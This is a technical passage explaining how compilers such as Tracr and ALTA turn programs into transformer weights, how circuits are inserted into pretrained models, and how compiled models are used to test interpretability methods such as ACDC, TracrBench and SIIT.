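This network has no causal mask, so the program has to exclude later positions itself. Tracr can also compile programs for causal attention, where a selector that marks every position would have the same effect as `prevs`. Some programs have to change to work with causal attention. For example, the usual way to compute the length of the input fails because most positions can't attend to the last token.

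### Counting with the BOS token

The BOS token also lets Tracr compile `selector_width` directly into one head and one feed-forward block, using RASP's counting trick. The head uses β = 1 and takes `tokens:bos` as its value, so its output is just the weight on the BOS token. With w marked positions, that weight is

x = 1 / (1 + w)

and the feed-forward block recovers w as 1/x − 1.

The sorting program for distinct numbers counts the smaller tokens in this way. On "3 5 4 2" it gives:

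| Token | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tokens, w | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Output of the head, x | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1/x − 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A layer of ReLU neurons can't divide, but for inputs of up to five tokens the block can use steps instead, because x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6. If the steps lie halfway between these values, the output starts at 5 and drops by 1 at 0.183, 0.225, 0.292, 0.417 and 0.75. An input of 1/4 is past the first two steps, so the output is 3. For longer inputs the steps have to be much steeper, because the block must produce different outputs for averages that are very close together. For example, counts of 99 and 100 produce averages of 0.0100 and 0.0099.

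The head also writes a value at the BOS position. The feed-forward block removes this value because the rest of the network is built for a BOS position that holds only the marker and the constant.

In the sorting program, each token's count is the position it must move to. A second head uses the count as a key, so the block writes it in one-hot form. The query is the position number, so position 0 reads from the token with no smaller tokens, position 1 from the token with one smaller token, and so on. The output is "2 3 4 5". The whole network has two layers and 25 dimensions.

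Tracr computes the length of an input the same way, as the width of a selector that marks every position. In an example from DeepMind's documentation, Tracr compiles the three-line program for reverse into a network that turns "1 2 3" into "3 2 1".

### Layers, Craft and the final matrices

After giving each operation its own block or head, Tracr arranges these in layers. It places each one according to the longest path leading to it from the input, so that the results it needs are ready. It then applies further rules to merge layers whose contents can run in parallel. Finding the smallest possible network is a hard combinatorial problem, so Lindner and colleagues accept a correct arrangement that may be larger than necessary.

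The head in `frac_prevs` takes `is_x` as input, which a feed-forward block computes. Each transformer layer applies attention before its feed-forward block, so `is_x` goes into the feed-forward part of layer 1 and the head goes into layer 2. The attention part of layer 1 and the feed-forward part of layer 2 are unused and add zero to the residual stream.

One layer would be enough for this task, because `tokens:x` holds the same 0s and 1s as `is_x` and a head could average it directly. The compiled model's size therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the program, as RASP's layer counts do.

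Other programs can use the spare parts. `pair_balance` compares opening and closing brackets by running `frac_prevs` once for each and subtracting the results. It still fits into two layers because the two fractions don't depend on each other and the subtraction can use the last feed-forward part.

Up to this point, the compiler has described each block and head in Craft, a small linear algebra library in which every dimension has a name, rather than with ordinary matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare RASP to a programming language, Craft to assembly language and the weights to machine code. In Craft, the value part of the `frac_prevs` head is a rule that maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. The rule does not refer to row or column numbers, so Tracr can build the head without information about the network's other variables.

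In step 5, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions and joins them into one residual stream. Step 6 replaces the names with row and column numbers, combines the heads in each layer, and splits each W_QK and W_OV into the four matrices that a transformer normally stores. The result is a model in Haiku, a neural network library. Supporting a different transformer implementation only requires a new version of step 6. One reader posted a rough conversion to PyTorch in the online discussion of the release.

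The table shows how the finished network processes "bos x a c x". It omits three dimensions, `tokens:b`, `tokens:pad` and `indices:4`, which are 0 throughout.

| Dimension | BOS | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:bos` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `tokens:x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `tokens:c` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
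| `indices:0` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| `indices:3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | feed-forward part of layer 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | attention part of layer 2 |

The first nine rows never change. Layer 1 fills in `is_x`, layer 2 fills in `frac_prevs`, and the output step reads the last row.

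### Why "or" does not fit into one head

RASP programmers can combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr doesn't support this in general. The compiler can easily handle "not" by swapping true and false in the comparison.

An attention head can also compute the "and" of two selectors. Adding their direct attention matrices gives a position a score of 2 if both selectors mark it, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. With β = 3/2, these scores scale to 200, 100 and 0, and the BOS token scores 150. If both selectors mark any of the same positions, those positions share nearly all the weight. Otherwise, nearly all of it goes to the BOS token. The first version of the Tracr paper had ruled this out. A reader with the username Gurkenglas proposed the construction on the forum LessWrong, where Lindner and colleagues agreed that it works. They corrected the paper but didn't add the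 feature to the compiler.

The same sum fails for "or". Suppose every position holds a letter and a digit, and a head should read from positions that share the current letter or the current digit. If the current position holds "a" and 1, the scores are:

| Letter and digit at the key | Same letter | Same digit | Should the head read it? | Sum | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, 1 | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 200 |
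| b, 1 | no | yes | yes | 1 | 100 |
| a, 2 | yes | no | yes | 1 | 100 |
| b, 2 | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The first three positions should each get a third of the weight, but the first gets practically all of it. A smaller scaling factor would make the three weights more equal, but it would also give the fourth position a noticeable share.

Choosing other weights doesn't solve the problem. The letter and the digit are in separate dimensions, so each adds its own amount to the score. Replacing the key's "a" with a "b" therefore changes the score by the same amount whatever the digit is. But "or" requires the score to stay the same when the digit is 1, since the head should read both positions equally, and to drop sharply when the digit is 2.

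Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this as Lemma F.1. It covers two selectors whose queries and keys occupy four separate sets of dimensions. If one head can represent their "or", then either one selector is constant or both are rank-1. A rank-1 selector marks the same keys for every query, except queries for which it marks none. For example, "the key is an 'a'" is rank-1, but "the key is the same letter as the query" is not. The lemma doesn't establish whether "or" works for rank-1 selectors, and there are exceptions when the variables are related. For example, if two selectors never mark the same position, no score reaches 2 and the plain sum works with β = 1/2.

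If both selectors compare the same two variables, the programmer can merge them into one comparison. For example, "earlier position or same position" becomes `<=`. In other cases, the programmer can create a product variable, whose values are pairs. In the example above, a feed-forward block first combines the letter and the digit into one categorical variable with values such as "a1" and "b2". The direct attention matrix has a separate entry for each combination of pairs, so it can hold a 1 for each of the first three rows of the table and a 0 for the fourth.

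Product variables need many dimensions. The letter and the digit take 36 dimensions separately, and their product takes another 260. Combining two position numbers in a network for 100 tokens would take 10,000. Tracr could create such variables automatically, but Lindner and colleagues decided against it, partly because of the added dimensions. They also wanted each selector in the program to correspond to exactly one head in the network, and product variables require extra feed-forward blocks.

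Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting with repeated tokens needs such a combination to break ties by position. The Tracr version avoids it by adding a small multiple of the position number to each value. With a multiple of 0.1, the input "3 1 3" becomes 3, 1.1 and 3.2. The values are now all different, so a single comparison is enough.

### From RASP to Tracr's dialect

Tracr makes three changes to RASP: it disallows most combinations of selectors, requires an encoding for every s-op and makes the BOS token mandatory. Lindner and colleagues could still write programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, although they had to modify some of them.

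The ground truth for a compiled model is its program, including any errors, so users should check the code and not rely on the program's name. For example, `dyck-n` is meant to test whether a string with n types of bracket is balanced. It computes a running balance for each type, then checks that no balance is ever negative and that all are zero at the end. It never checks which bracket opened last, so it would accept "([)]". The compiled network therefore has no Dyck-2 algorithm for a researcher to find.

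### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Tracr leaves out layer normalization. A numerical variable stores its value as a magnitude, so rescaling the vectors would change the value by a different factor at each position. Most trained transformers include normalization, and their weights have to work with it.

Every variable also keeps its own dimensions from the first layer to the last, even if only one layer uses it, so a compiled model has none of the superposition that can make trained networks hard to read. At the first "x" in the example, five of the 14 dimensions are nonzero. Lindner and colleagues also experimented with using gradient descent to compress compiled models, which forces variables to share dimensions.

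The variables in a compiled model line up with the axes of the residual stream, so `is_x` appears as a single number in the vector at each position. In a trained network, a feature usually corresponds to a direction that involves many dimensions. Lindner and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which is to rotate the compiled model's residual stream and adjust the weights to match. This would hide the variables without changing the output, but the standard compiler doesn't do it.

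Two further differences come from RASP itself. Compiled heads have binary attention patterns, and compiled models return one definite answer instead of probabilities. Many circuits in language models work by making some tokens a little more likely and others a little less, and a RASP program can't describe this. It also can't describe a loop. *ALTA* later introduced a language and compiler that support loops.

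Finally, each block follows a hand-written template. Nothing suggests that gradient descent tends to arrive at the same weights, though in principle it could. Lindner and colleagues propose training the blocks separately and then assembling them, which would make the weights more realistic while keeping the overall program fixed.

Lindner and colleagues think a better compiler could remove many of the differences between compiled and trained models, but that compiled models will always be simpler. They doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. An interpretability tool might succeed on a compiled model only because the variables are separate and aligned with the axes, and then fail on a trained one. They therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They add that a method could depend on properties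 that only trained models have, so failure on a compiled model also needs careful interpretation.

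## Other compilers, and programs written into trained language models

In a Tracr network, each step of the program runs once, in its own layer, so a longer computation needs a deeper network. Other compilers avoid this by running the same layers many times. A separate line of work puts programs inside pretrained language models, where they have to run in the same network as the model's existing computations.

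### Looped transformers

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer whose output becomes its next input. Its weights implement a processor that can carry out one kind of instruction, and the program is part of the input. Some positions hold the program's instructions, others store its data, and the rest form a scratchpad for the values in use. Each position also has a position vector that serves as its address.

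The instruction, SUBLEQ(A, B, C), subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With enough memory, a computer that has only this instruction can run any program.

One pass through the layers carries out one instruction:

1. Fetch: an attention head uses the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, as its query and copies that instruction into the scratchpad.
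2. Read: the addresses A and B become queries, and attention copies the two numbers into the scratchpad.
3. Compute: the network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the result.
4. Write: attention copies the result back to address B.
5. Branch: the program counter changes to C or to the next instruction.

The following program counts a number n down to zero. The addresses `one` and `zero` hold the numbers 1 and 0.

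```
1: SUBLEQ(one, n, 3)
2: SUBLEQ(zero, zero, 1)
3: stop
```

For n = 2 it takes three cycles:

| Cycle | Instruction | Subtraction | Stored at | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | `n` | 2, because 1 is above zero |
| 2 | 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | `zero` | 1, because 0 is not above zero |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | `n` | 3, because 0 is not above zero |

For n = 100, the same network needs 199 cycles, whereas RASP has no loops of this kind.

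The SUBLEQ network has nine layers with two heads each. Giannou and colleagues also built 13-layer networks whose richer instruction can apply functions such as matrix multiplication. These networks invert matrices and train a small neural network by gradient descent. The depth depends only on the instruction, so a longer program needs more input positions and cycles but no more layers. *Loom*, a later looped computer with eight layers, runs programs compiled from C.

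Attention isn't necessary for this kind of universality. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a looped 23-layer ReLU network that also runs SUBLEQ. But that network keeps its whole memory in one vector, so its width grows in step with the memory. The transformer stores extra memory in extra positions, so its vectors only have to be wide enough to hold the longer addresses.

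These constructions prove that some set of weights makes a transformer work as a general-purpose computer. Giannou and colleagues speculate that models such as GPT-3 may use similar subroutines, but they urge caution because their method of choosing weights has nothing in common with training.

### ALTA: rules in shared layers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues at Google created *ALTA*, a language and compiler, to study both what transformers can express and what they learn. Every layer has the same weights, as in a looped transformer, but in ALTA the weights contain the program itself. The network can stop once a chosen variable shows that every position has finished.

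An ALTA program lists its variables, its attention heads and a set of rules for the feed-forward layer. The program for parity gives each position a bit called `parity`, which starts as the input bit, and a flag called `done`, which is initially true only at the first position. In every layer, each position reads both variables from its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position itself isn't, it flips its own `parity` if the neighbour's is 1, then marks itself as done. On the input 1 0 1, this gives:

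| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position now holds 0, because the input has an even number of 1s. An input of N bits needs N − 1 layers, so the program doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs for parity, which assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Unlike Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network, the program doesn't need more numerical precision for longer inputs.

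The rules also make the feed-forward layers smaller. Tracr's lookup tables need a neuron for every combination of input values, while ALTA needs only one per rule. For example, checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words would take a full table of 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries, but only 1,000 rules. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalization and can't represent probabilities over possible outputs.

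### What training finds on the same tasks

Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity. Two go through the bits in order, one using absolute position numbers and the other using relative positions such as "one to the left". The third counts the 1s in a single layer and takes the remainder after division by 2. All three compiled networks were correct on every test input.

The researchers then trained the feed-forward weights instead of compiling them, and kept the rest of the network compiled. They trained these weights to reproduce the program's variables after every step, which they call trace supervision. They used inputs of up to 20 bits for training and 21 to 40 bits for testing.

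| Program | Layers needed | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, absolute positions | grows with length | fails |
| Step by step, relative positions | grows with length | succeeds |
| Count and remainder | 1 | succeeds only if the number of 1s occurred in training |

With absolute positions, the network never learns what to do at position 21. The counting network has no entry for a count that didn't appear in training. Shaw and colleagues can predict such failures without training a network. They delete every rule and condition that the program doesn't need for the training examples. If the reduced program fails on the test inputs, a network trained on the same examples will probably fail too.

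They also proved that the compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum only if nothing in the program can be deleted in this way. At a strict local optimum, slightly changing any single weight increases the training loss. Even if nothing can be deleted, training may end up at a different optimum.

Ordinary training, on inputs and answers alone, did not produce the step-by-step solution. Every variant that Shaw and colleagues trained behaved like the counting program and failed when an input had more 1s than any in the training data. Yet the reduced counting program has 31 rules, compared with seven for the reduced step-by-step program with relative positions. If training tends to produce simple programs, as Zhou and colleagues conjecture, the number of ALTA rules is the wrong measure of simplicity here. The networks behaved like the program that needs the fewest layers.

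SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", shows the same gap. An ALTA program parses the command into a tree and reads the actions off it. The compiled network is correct on the whole dataset, and the reduced program also passes the hardest test splits. The longest examples take up to 512 layers, so Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. All of them generalized poorly, and extra layers didn't help.

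A compiled network that adds N-digit numbers in N + 2 layers was correct on every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. Shaw and colleagues also wrote a SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues introduced another way to repeat steps in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, using a language called PSL. A PSL program is a list of rules that write new values into variables when other variables have certain values, and the list can run repeatedly until a stopping condition holds. The researchers wrote a PSL program that copies a pattern from a single example. Given "the program was translated by a compiler" and the answer "translated (a compiler, the program)", the program turns "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". PSL can express any computation, but it compiles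 to a modified transformer with only attention layers. Smolensky and colleagues therefore offer its mechanisms as hypotheses about trained language models, to be tested separately.

### Distilling a program into GPT-2

Tracr's matrices can't be inserted directly into a pretrained model, because the model has layer normalization and its residual stream is already in use. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) instead compiles a program with Tracr, then uses gradient descent to fine-tune GPT-2-large until a linear map can recover the compiled network's variables from GPT-2-large's residual stream.

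The training loss has three parts, which reward correct answers, reward agreement between the mapped residual stream and the compiled one, and keep the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to what they were before. During training, the method replaces everything outside the mapped directions with the corresponding part from another example, so that the model has to use the program's variables to find the answer.

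Vergara-Browne and Soto tried three tasks on which GPT-2 had scored almost zero. The injected models reached 99.9 per cent on checking brackets while ignoring how different types nest, 99.2 per cent on counting the "x"s in a text, and 95.0 per cent on addition. Fine-tuning without the compiled program scored higher on all three, at 99.7 to 100 per cent.

The model mostly kept its other abilities. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed at about 58.8 per cent, and its perplexity on Shakespeare rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews changed more, from 67.4 per cent to between 64.0 and 75.2 per cent, depending on the task injected. Each experiment used only one random seed.

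Tests on unusual inputs indicate whether the model runs the program. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Would the compiled program succeed? | Fine-tuning only | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets with the last one missing | yes | 75.3 | 96.6 |
| Brackets with a fourth, unfamiliar type | no | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Sums such as 299 + 1, with a carry through every digit | yes | 49.1 | 47.8 |
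| Counting in texts that contain only "x"s | yes | 33.3 | 21.9 |
| Counting "x"s with every "y" changed to "z" | yes | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The injected model often fails where the program would succeed, and it handles a bracket type that the program doesn't cover. It therefore hasn't learned the exact program, although injection clearly helped with brackets. In the bracket model, adding noise to the program's variables reduced accuracy more than adding the same amount of noise in random directions, which suggests that the model uses those variables, at least on familiar inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto hope that such models can serve as test cases for interpretability methods, but that requires a known mechanism, and this evidence only partly establishes what the mechanism is.

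### Exact circuits in pretrained models

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah calculated the circuits' weights directly, without any training, and had to deal with normalization, position encodings and the lack of free space in the residual stream.

Both models use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. A circuit that stores 7 may therefore read it as 1.4 at one token and 0.07 at another, and the scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold. Sah stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. The pair then becomes 1.4 and 0.2, or 0.07 and 0.01, and the ratio is 7 both times.

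To recover the number, the feed-forward layer has to divide one value by the other. Each of its neurons multiplies two inputs after passing one of them through the function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For a scaled number v and a scaled reference r, Sah uses the identity

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘ r) · (−eᵘ v) du = v / r

where u runs from minus infinity to infinity. A few dozen neurons approximate the integral, with weights that grow by a factor of about 1.73 from one neuron to the next. Over the range that these neurons cover, this spacing causes a relative error of less than a thousandth of one per cent.

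Granite uses rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. If a circuit needs the token four places back, for example, an ordinary choice of weights gives that token a score of 1 but gives its neighbours at least 0.61. Sah makes some of the weights negative, which lowers the score to −0.355 or less at all wrong positions within 1,024 tokens of the target. Tokens with no data for the circuit have a score of 0, so they receive the attention when the target has no data, much as the BOS token does in Tracr.

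Qwen 3.5 alternates attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which process text recurrently. The Qwen circuit uses the part of the DeltaNet layers that can look up to three tokens back, and it doesn't use attention.

The residual stream has no unused directions, so a circuit inside it would overwrite information that the model uses. Sah therefore widened the stream from 2,560 entries to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. RMSNorm then averages over more entries, which would enlarge the original ones, so he multiplied them by √(d / (d + K)), where d is the old width and K is the number of new entries. This factor is 0.71 for Qwen.

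Sah reports 99.17 per cent accuracy for Granite and 100 per cent for Qwen on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits. Running the circuit at higher numerical precision brought Granite to 100 per cent as well. The same models reached only 42.2 and 61.7 per cent after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The circuits don't handle division, and they multiply only numbers short enough to fit their fixed layout.

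Sah also reports that the modified models passed all 14 pre-registered tests for worse language performance, and that the circuits never switched on in 11,134 unrelated inputs. After an answer, the models continued the sentence normally in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. The main drawback is size. Stored as ordinary dense matrices, the widened models have 7.2 and 10.2 billion parameters, so Sah keeps the circuits in a separate compact form.

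### Processors and small models inside Qwen

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reports that two other projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, put a whole processor into Qwen3.5-4B. The processor advances as the model generates tokens, so ordinary text generation serves as its loop. QwenPU used the processor to run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program, but needed about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

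LM² needs only one token per character because Chawla and Dhiman compile the story-writer into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained the story-writer, a small model, to be easy to compile. Each of its hidden neurons adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons in the host model can reproduce this exactly.

The host's number format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number only up to 256 in size, so Chawla and Dhiman limit the range of each sum. This limit makes the compiled story-writer's predictions worse. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the one in QwenPU (lower is better).

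The story-writer occupies 40 new layers before Qwen's original 24, and has its own space in a widened residual stream. Each character of the story's text is a special token that includes a position number, and DeltaNet layers store the preceding characters, so their order doesn't have to be computed from rotary encodings. On ordinary text, the new layers output exactly zero. Chawla and Dhiman rescaled Qwen's normalization weights to fit the wider stream, which leaves Qwen's computation unchanged apart from rounding. But the combined model is 18.1 GB, while 0.8 billion parameters in bfloat16 need about 1.6 GB.

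In the developers' test runs, the compiled story-writer produced the same characters as a standalone version. All these figures, like Sah's, come from the developers' own tests.

### Networks that language models write

In a different result from November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout, in one reply and without running any code. Independent groups have replicated this result. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Their three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report.

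The network takes in a 10 × 10 grid showing where the game's objects are. It has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no attention, so it is not a transformer, and the result doesn't show that a language model can write working attention heads.

MIT's comparison with a trained network that scored only 25 probably exaggerates the achievement. Goworek and colleagues cite other work in which a well-tuned version of the same training method scored about 679, although the scoring may differ. On two other games, the replication averaged 66 against the original 53 on Asterix, but 26 against 53 on Seaquest.

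Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that play two altered versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. These networks scored 515 on average, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra wasn't simply reproducing a known network.

Astra appears to work like a compiler, first planning a strategy and then translating it into weights. Only 815 of the Breakout network's weights are nonzero. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two language models independently translated the weights back into Python programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Older models could write good Python programs for these games but not good networks. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored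 580, while its networks scored about 31.

The method works much worse when there is no obvious program to translate. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0 per cent, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7 per cent. The replication took three days, and the researchers note that Astra and another of the tested models wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

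## Testing interpretability methods on models with a known program

Researchers developing a circuit-finding tool usually have to test it against circuits that other people found by hand, and those circuits may be wrong. A standard example is the published circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Ann and Ben went home, Ben gave the keys to" with "Ann". *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked this circuit by replacing each component's output with its output on a different sentence. Some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some components inside it. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer, which the original study had left out, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

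A model with a known program avoids this problem. The researcher builds the model, runs the tool without giving it the program, and scores the result against the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to build such a model. One is to compile a program into weights, as Tracr does. The other is to train a network while forcing it to follow a chosen explanation.

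### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues used compiled models to study superposition. To make the variables share dimensions, they added a matrix W that compresses each layer's output from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. The transpose of W expands the result again whenever a layer reads it. They trained only W, using gradient descent, and left all other weights as Tracr compiled them. The training loss is the error in the final answer plus the squared difference between the compressed and original models' outputs at every layer.

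For `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of "x"s so far, six dimensions work essentially as well as the original 14, but with fewer than six the error rises. Since the meaning of all 14 dimensions is known, Lindner and colleagues could see what happened to each variable. In a version with eight dimensions, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly keep separate dimensions. The letters "a", "b" and "c" disappear, because the program only checks whether a token is an "x". The position numbers get overlapping directions, which causes little interference because only one of them is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, does not separate needed from unneeded variables this way.

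These results match the earlier experiments on superposition in toy models. In the compressed model, `is_x` and `tokens:x` also partly overlap, apparently because they carry the same information. The earlier experiments had not covered this.

The compressed version of the compiled model for sorting distinct numbers still sorts almost perfectly, but its layer outputs have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled model stores this variable in one-hot form, while the compressed model uses a single dimension, which suggests that it stores the position as a number.

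So a network can give the right answers and still use a different mechanism from the one its designers intended, even when all but one of its matrices are frozen and training penalizes differences at every layer. The original program is then no longer a reliable standard for judging interpretability tools, because a tool that correctly reported a numerical encoding in the compressed network would be marked wrong. Lindner and colleagues see this as a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also as a way to study which encodings training tends to produce.

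### ACDC on compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two Tracr models to test ACDC, a method that finds a circuit by deleting connections, or edges. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from another input. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

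The true circuits have 10 edges for `frac_prevs` and 15 for `reverse`. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, and with a method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score. They measured how well each method separates circuit edges from other edges across all thresholds, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A perfect method scores 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. They filled the gaps between tested thresholds pessimistically, so a method can score well below 0.5.

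| Replacement value | Program | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from another input | `frac_prevs` | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| from another input | reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| zero | `frac_prevs` | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| zero | reverse | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With values from another input, the importance score did best on reverse, although the paper's main text claims that ACDC did.

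Reverse is difficult for ACDC partly because some of the program's steps depend only on position. For any four-token input, `opp_index` is [3, 2, 1, 0], so swapping in its value from another four-token input changes nothing, and ACDC would delete the edge. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the positions in the replacement inputs, but ACDC still scored only 0.200.

Replacing values with zero probably works so well because the unused parts of a compiled model already output zero. Deleting their edges has no effect, so any threshold above zero removes them.

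Trained models don't have this property, and the zeros made ACDC perform worse on them. Its AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.906 on a circuit that completes Python documentation, from 0.853 to 0.701 on one that compares years, and from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI. The answer keys for these three circuits are hand-made and may contain errors. Still, a researcher who had tuned ACDC on compiled models would have chosen the worse setting for trained ones.

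Conmy and colleagues also built a tiny transformer by hand to expose a weakness in all three methods. It has two attention heads that each output 1, and a feed-forward layer that computes the logical OR of their outputs, x and y, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

| Step in ACDC | First head, x | Second head, y | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Switch off the first head | 0 | 1 | 1 | delete it |
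| Switch off the second head as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep the second head |

ACDC and subnetwork probing each found only one of the two heads, and the importance score found neither. ACDC can miss one of two components wherever either is enough to produce the output.

### TracrBench

Two programs are too few to compare methods reliably. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. Other researchers had generated many random RASP programs to train decompilers, but Thurnherr and Scheurer wanted programs that perform recognisable tasks.

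TracrBench contains 121 RASP programs. GPT-4 was asked to write each one and got 49 right, and the other 72 were written by hand. A generated program counted as correct if it ran without errors, agreed with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, and passed Tracr's built-in validator. It also had to compile into a transformer that gave the right output on the same inputs.

In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo received 20 example programs and had five attempts at each of the remaining 101 tasks. It solved 57 in RASP, mostly the easy ones, but wrote correct Python for 96 per cent. Thurnherr and Scheurer blamed the scarcity of RASP in the training data and expected later models to improve.

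Most of the 121 programs use between three and ten RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and compiled weights look very different from trained ones. They argue that the test is fair because any method that works on trained models should also work on compiled ones.

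A method that does poorly on a compiled model can still do well elsewhere. When ACDC used values from another input, it scored only 0.200 on the compiled reverse model but 0.982 on the Python circuit. This supports Lindner and colleagues' warning that a failure on a compiled model needs careful interpretation.

### Training a network to follow a program

To answer the objection that compiled models are too clean, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to follow the circuits of compiled ones. The weights of these "semi-synthetic" networks look more natural because gradient descent sets them, but the training procedure enforces the mechanism.

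The procedure relies on interchange interventions. The researcher runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces one of the model's variables with the value it would have on another input, the source. Suppose a program computes t = 3x and then returns t + 2. For the base x = 1, it returns 5. For the source x = 4, t is 12. Using this value of t in the base run gives 12 + 2 = 14. If a network follows the program, the same swap in the component that represents t should also produce 14.

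An earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT), trains a network to pass this test. Gupta and colleagues point out that a network can pass it while other components interfere with the computation. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components, A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x. Only A has a counterpart in the program, namely t. With the same base and source, the swaps give:

| Component swapped | A | B | C | Network's output | Correct output |
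|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

IIT never tries the last two swaps, so it would accept this network. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds them. For every pair of base and source inputs, it does the following:

1. It picks one of the program's variables at random and swaps in the source value, both in the compiled model and in the matching component of the new network. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs.
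2. It picks a component that matches no variable and swaps in that component's source value. The loss penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base.
3. It runs the network on the base without a swap. The loss penalises wrong answers.

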